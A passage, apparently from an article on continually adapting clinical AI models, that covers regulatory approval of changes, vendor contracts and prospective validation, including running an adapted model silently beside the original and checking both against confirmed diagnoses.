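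| Have future changes approved in advance | Only through the vendor, or by seeking approval as the manufacturer |

The missing training pipeline is therefore a legal obstacle as well as a technical one, because even a hospital that adapts the model successfully would struggle to document how the vendor built it. The best time to solve this is before purchase, when the hospital can ask the vendor to include local adaptation in its plan, with agreed limits, a labelled test for each version and a right to return to the original. With an API-only model, the hospital also needs notice of the vendor's updates, which could invalidate its local tests.

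Maharana and colleagues call for prospective clinical validation, meaning tests on new patients as they arrive, before any clinic relies on a continually adapting model. A hospital could begin by running an adapted copy of its model without showing the predictions to doctors. As diagnoses are confirmed, it would check both versions against them, by scanner and by patient group. This would require little beyond computing time and record-keeping, and would start to provide the live comparison that medicine, driving and robotics all still lack.
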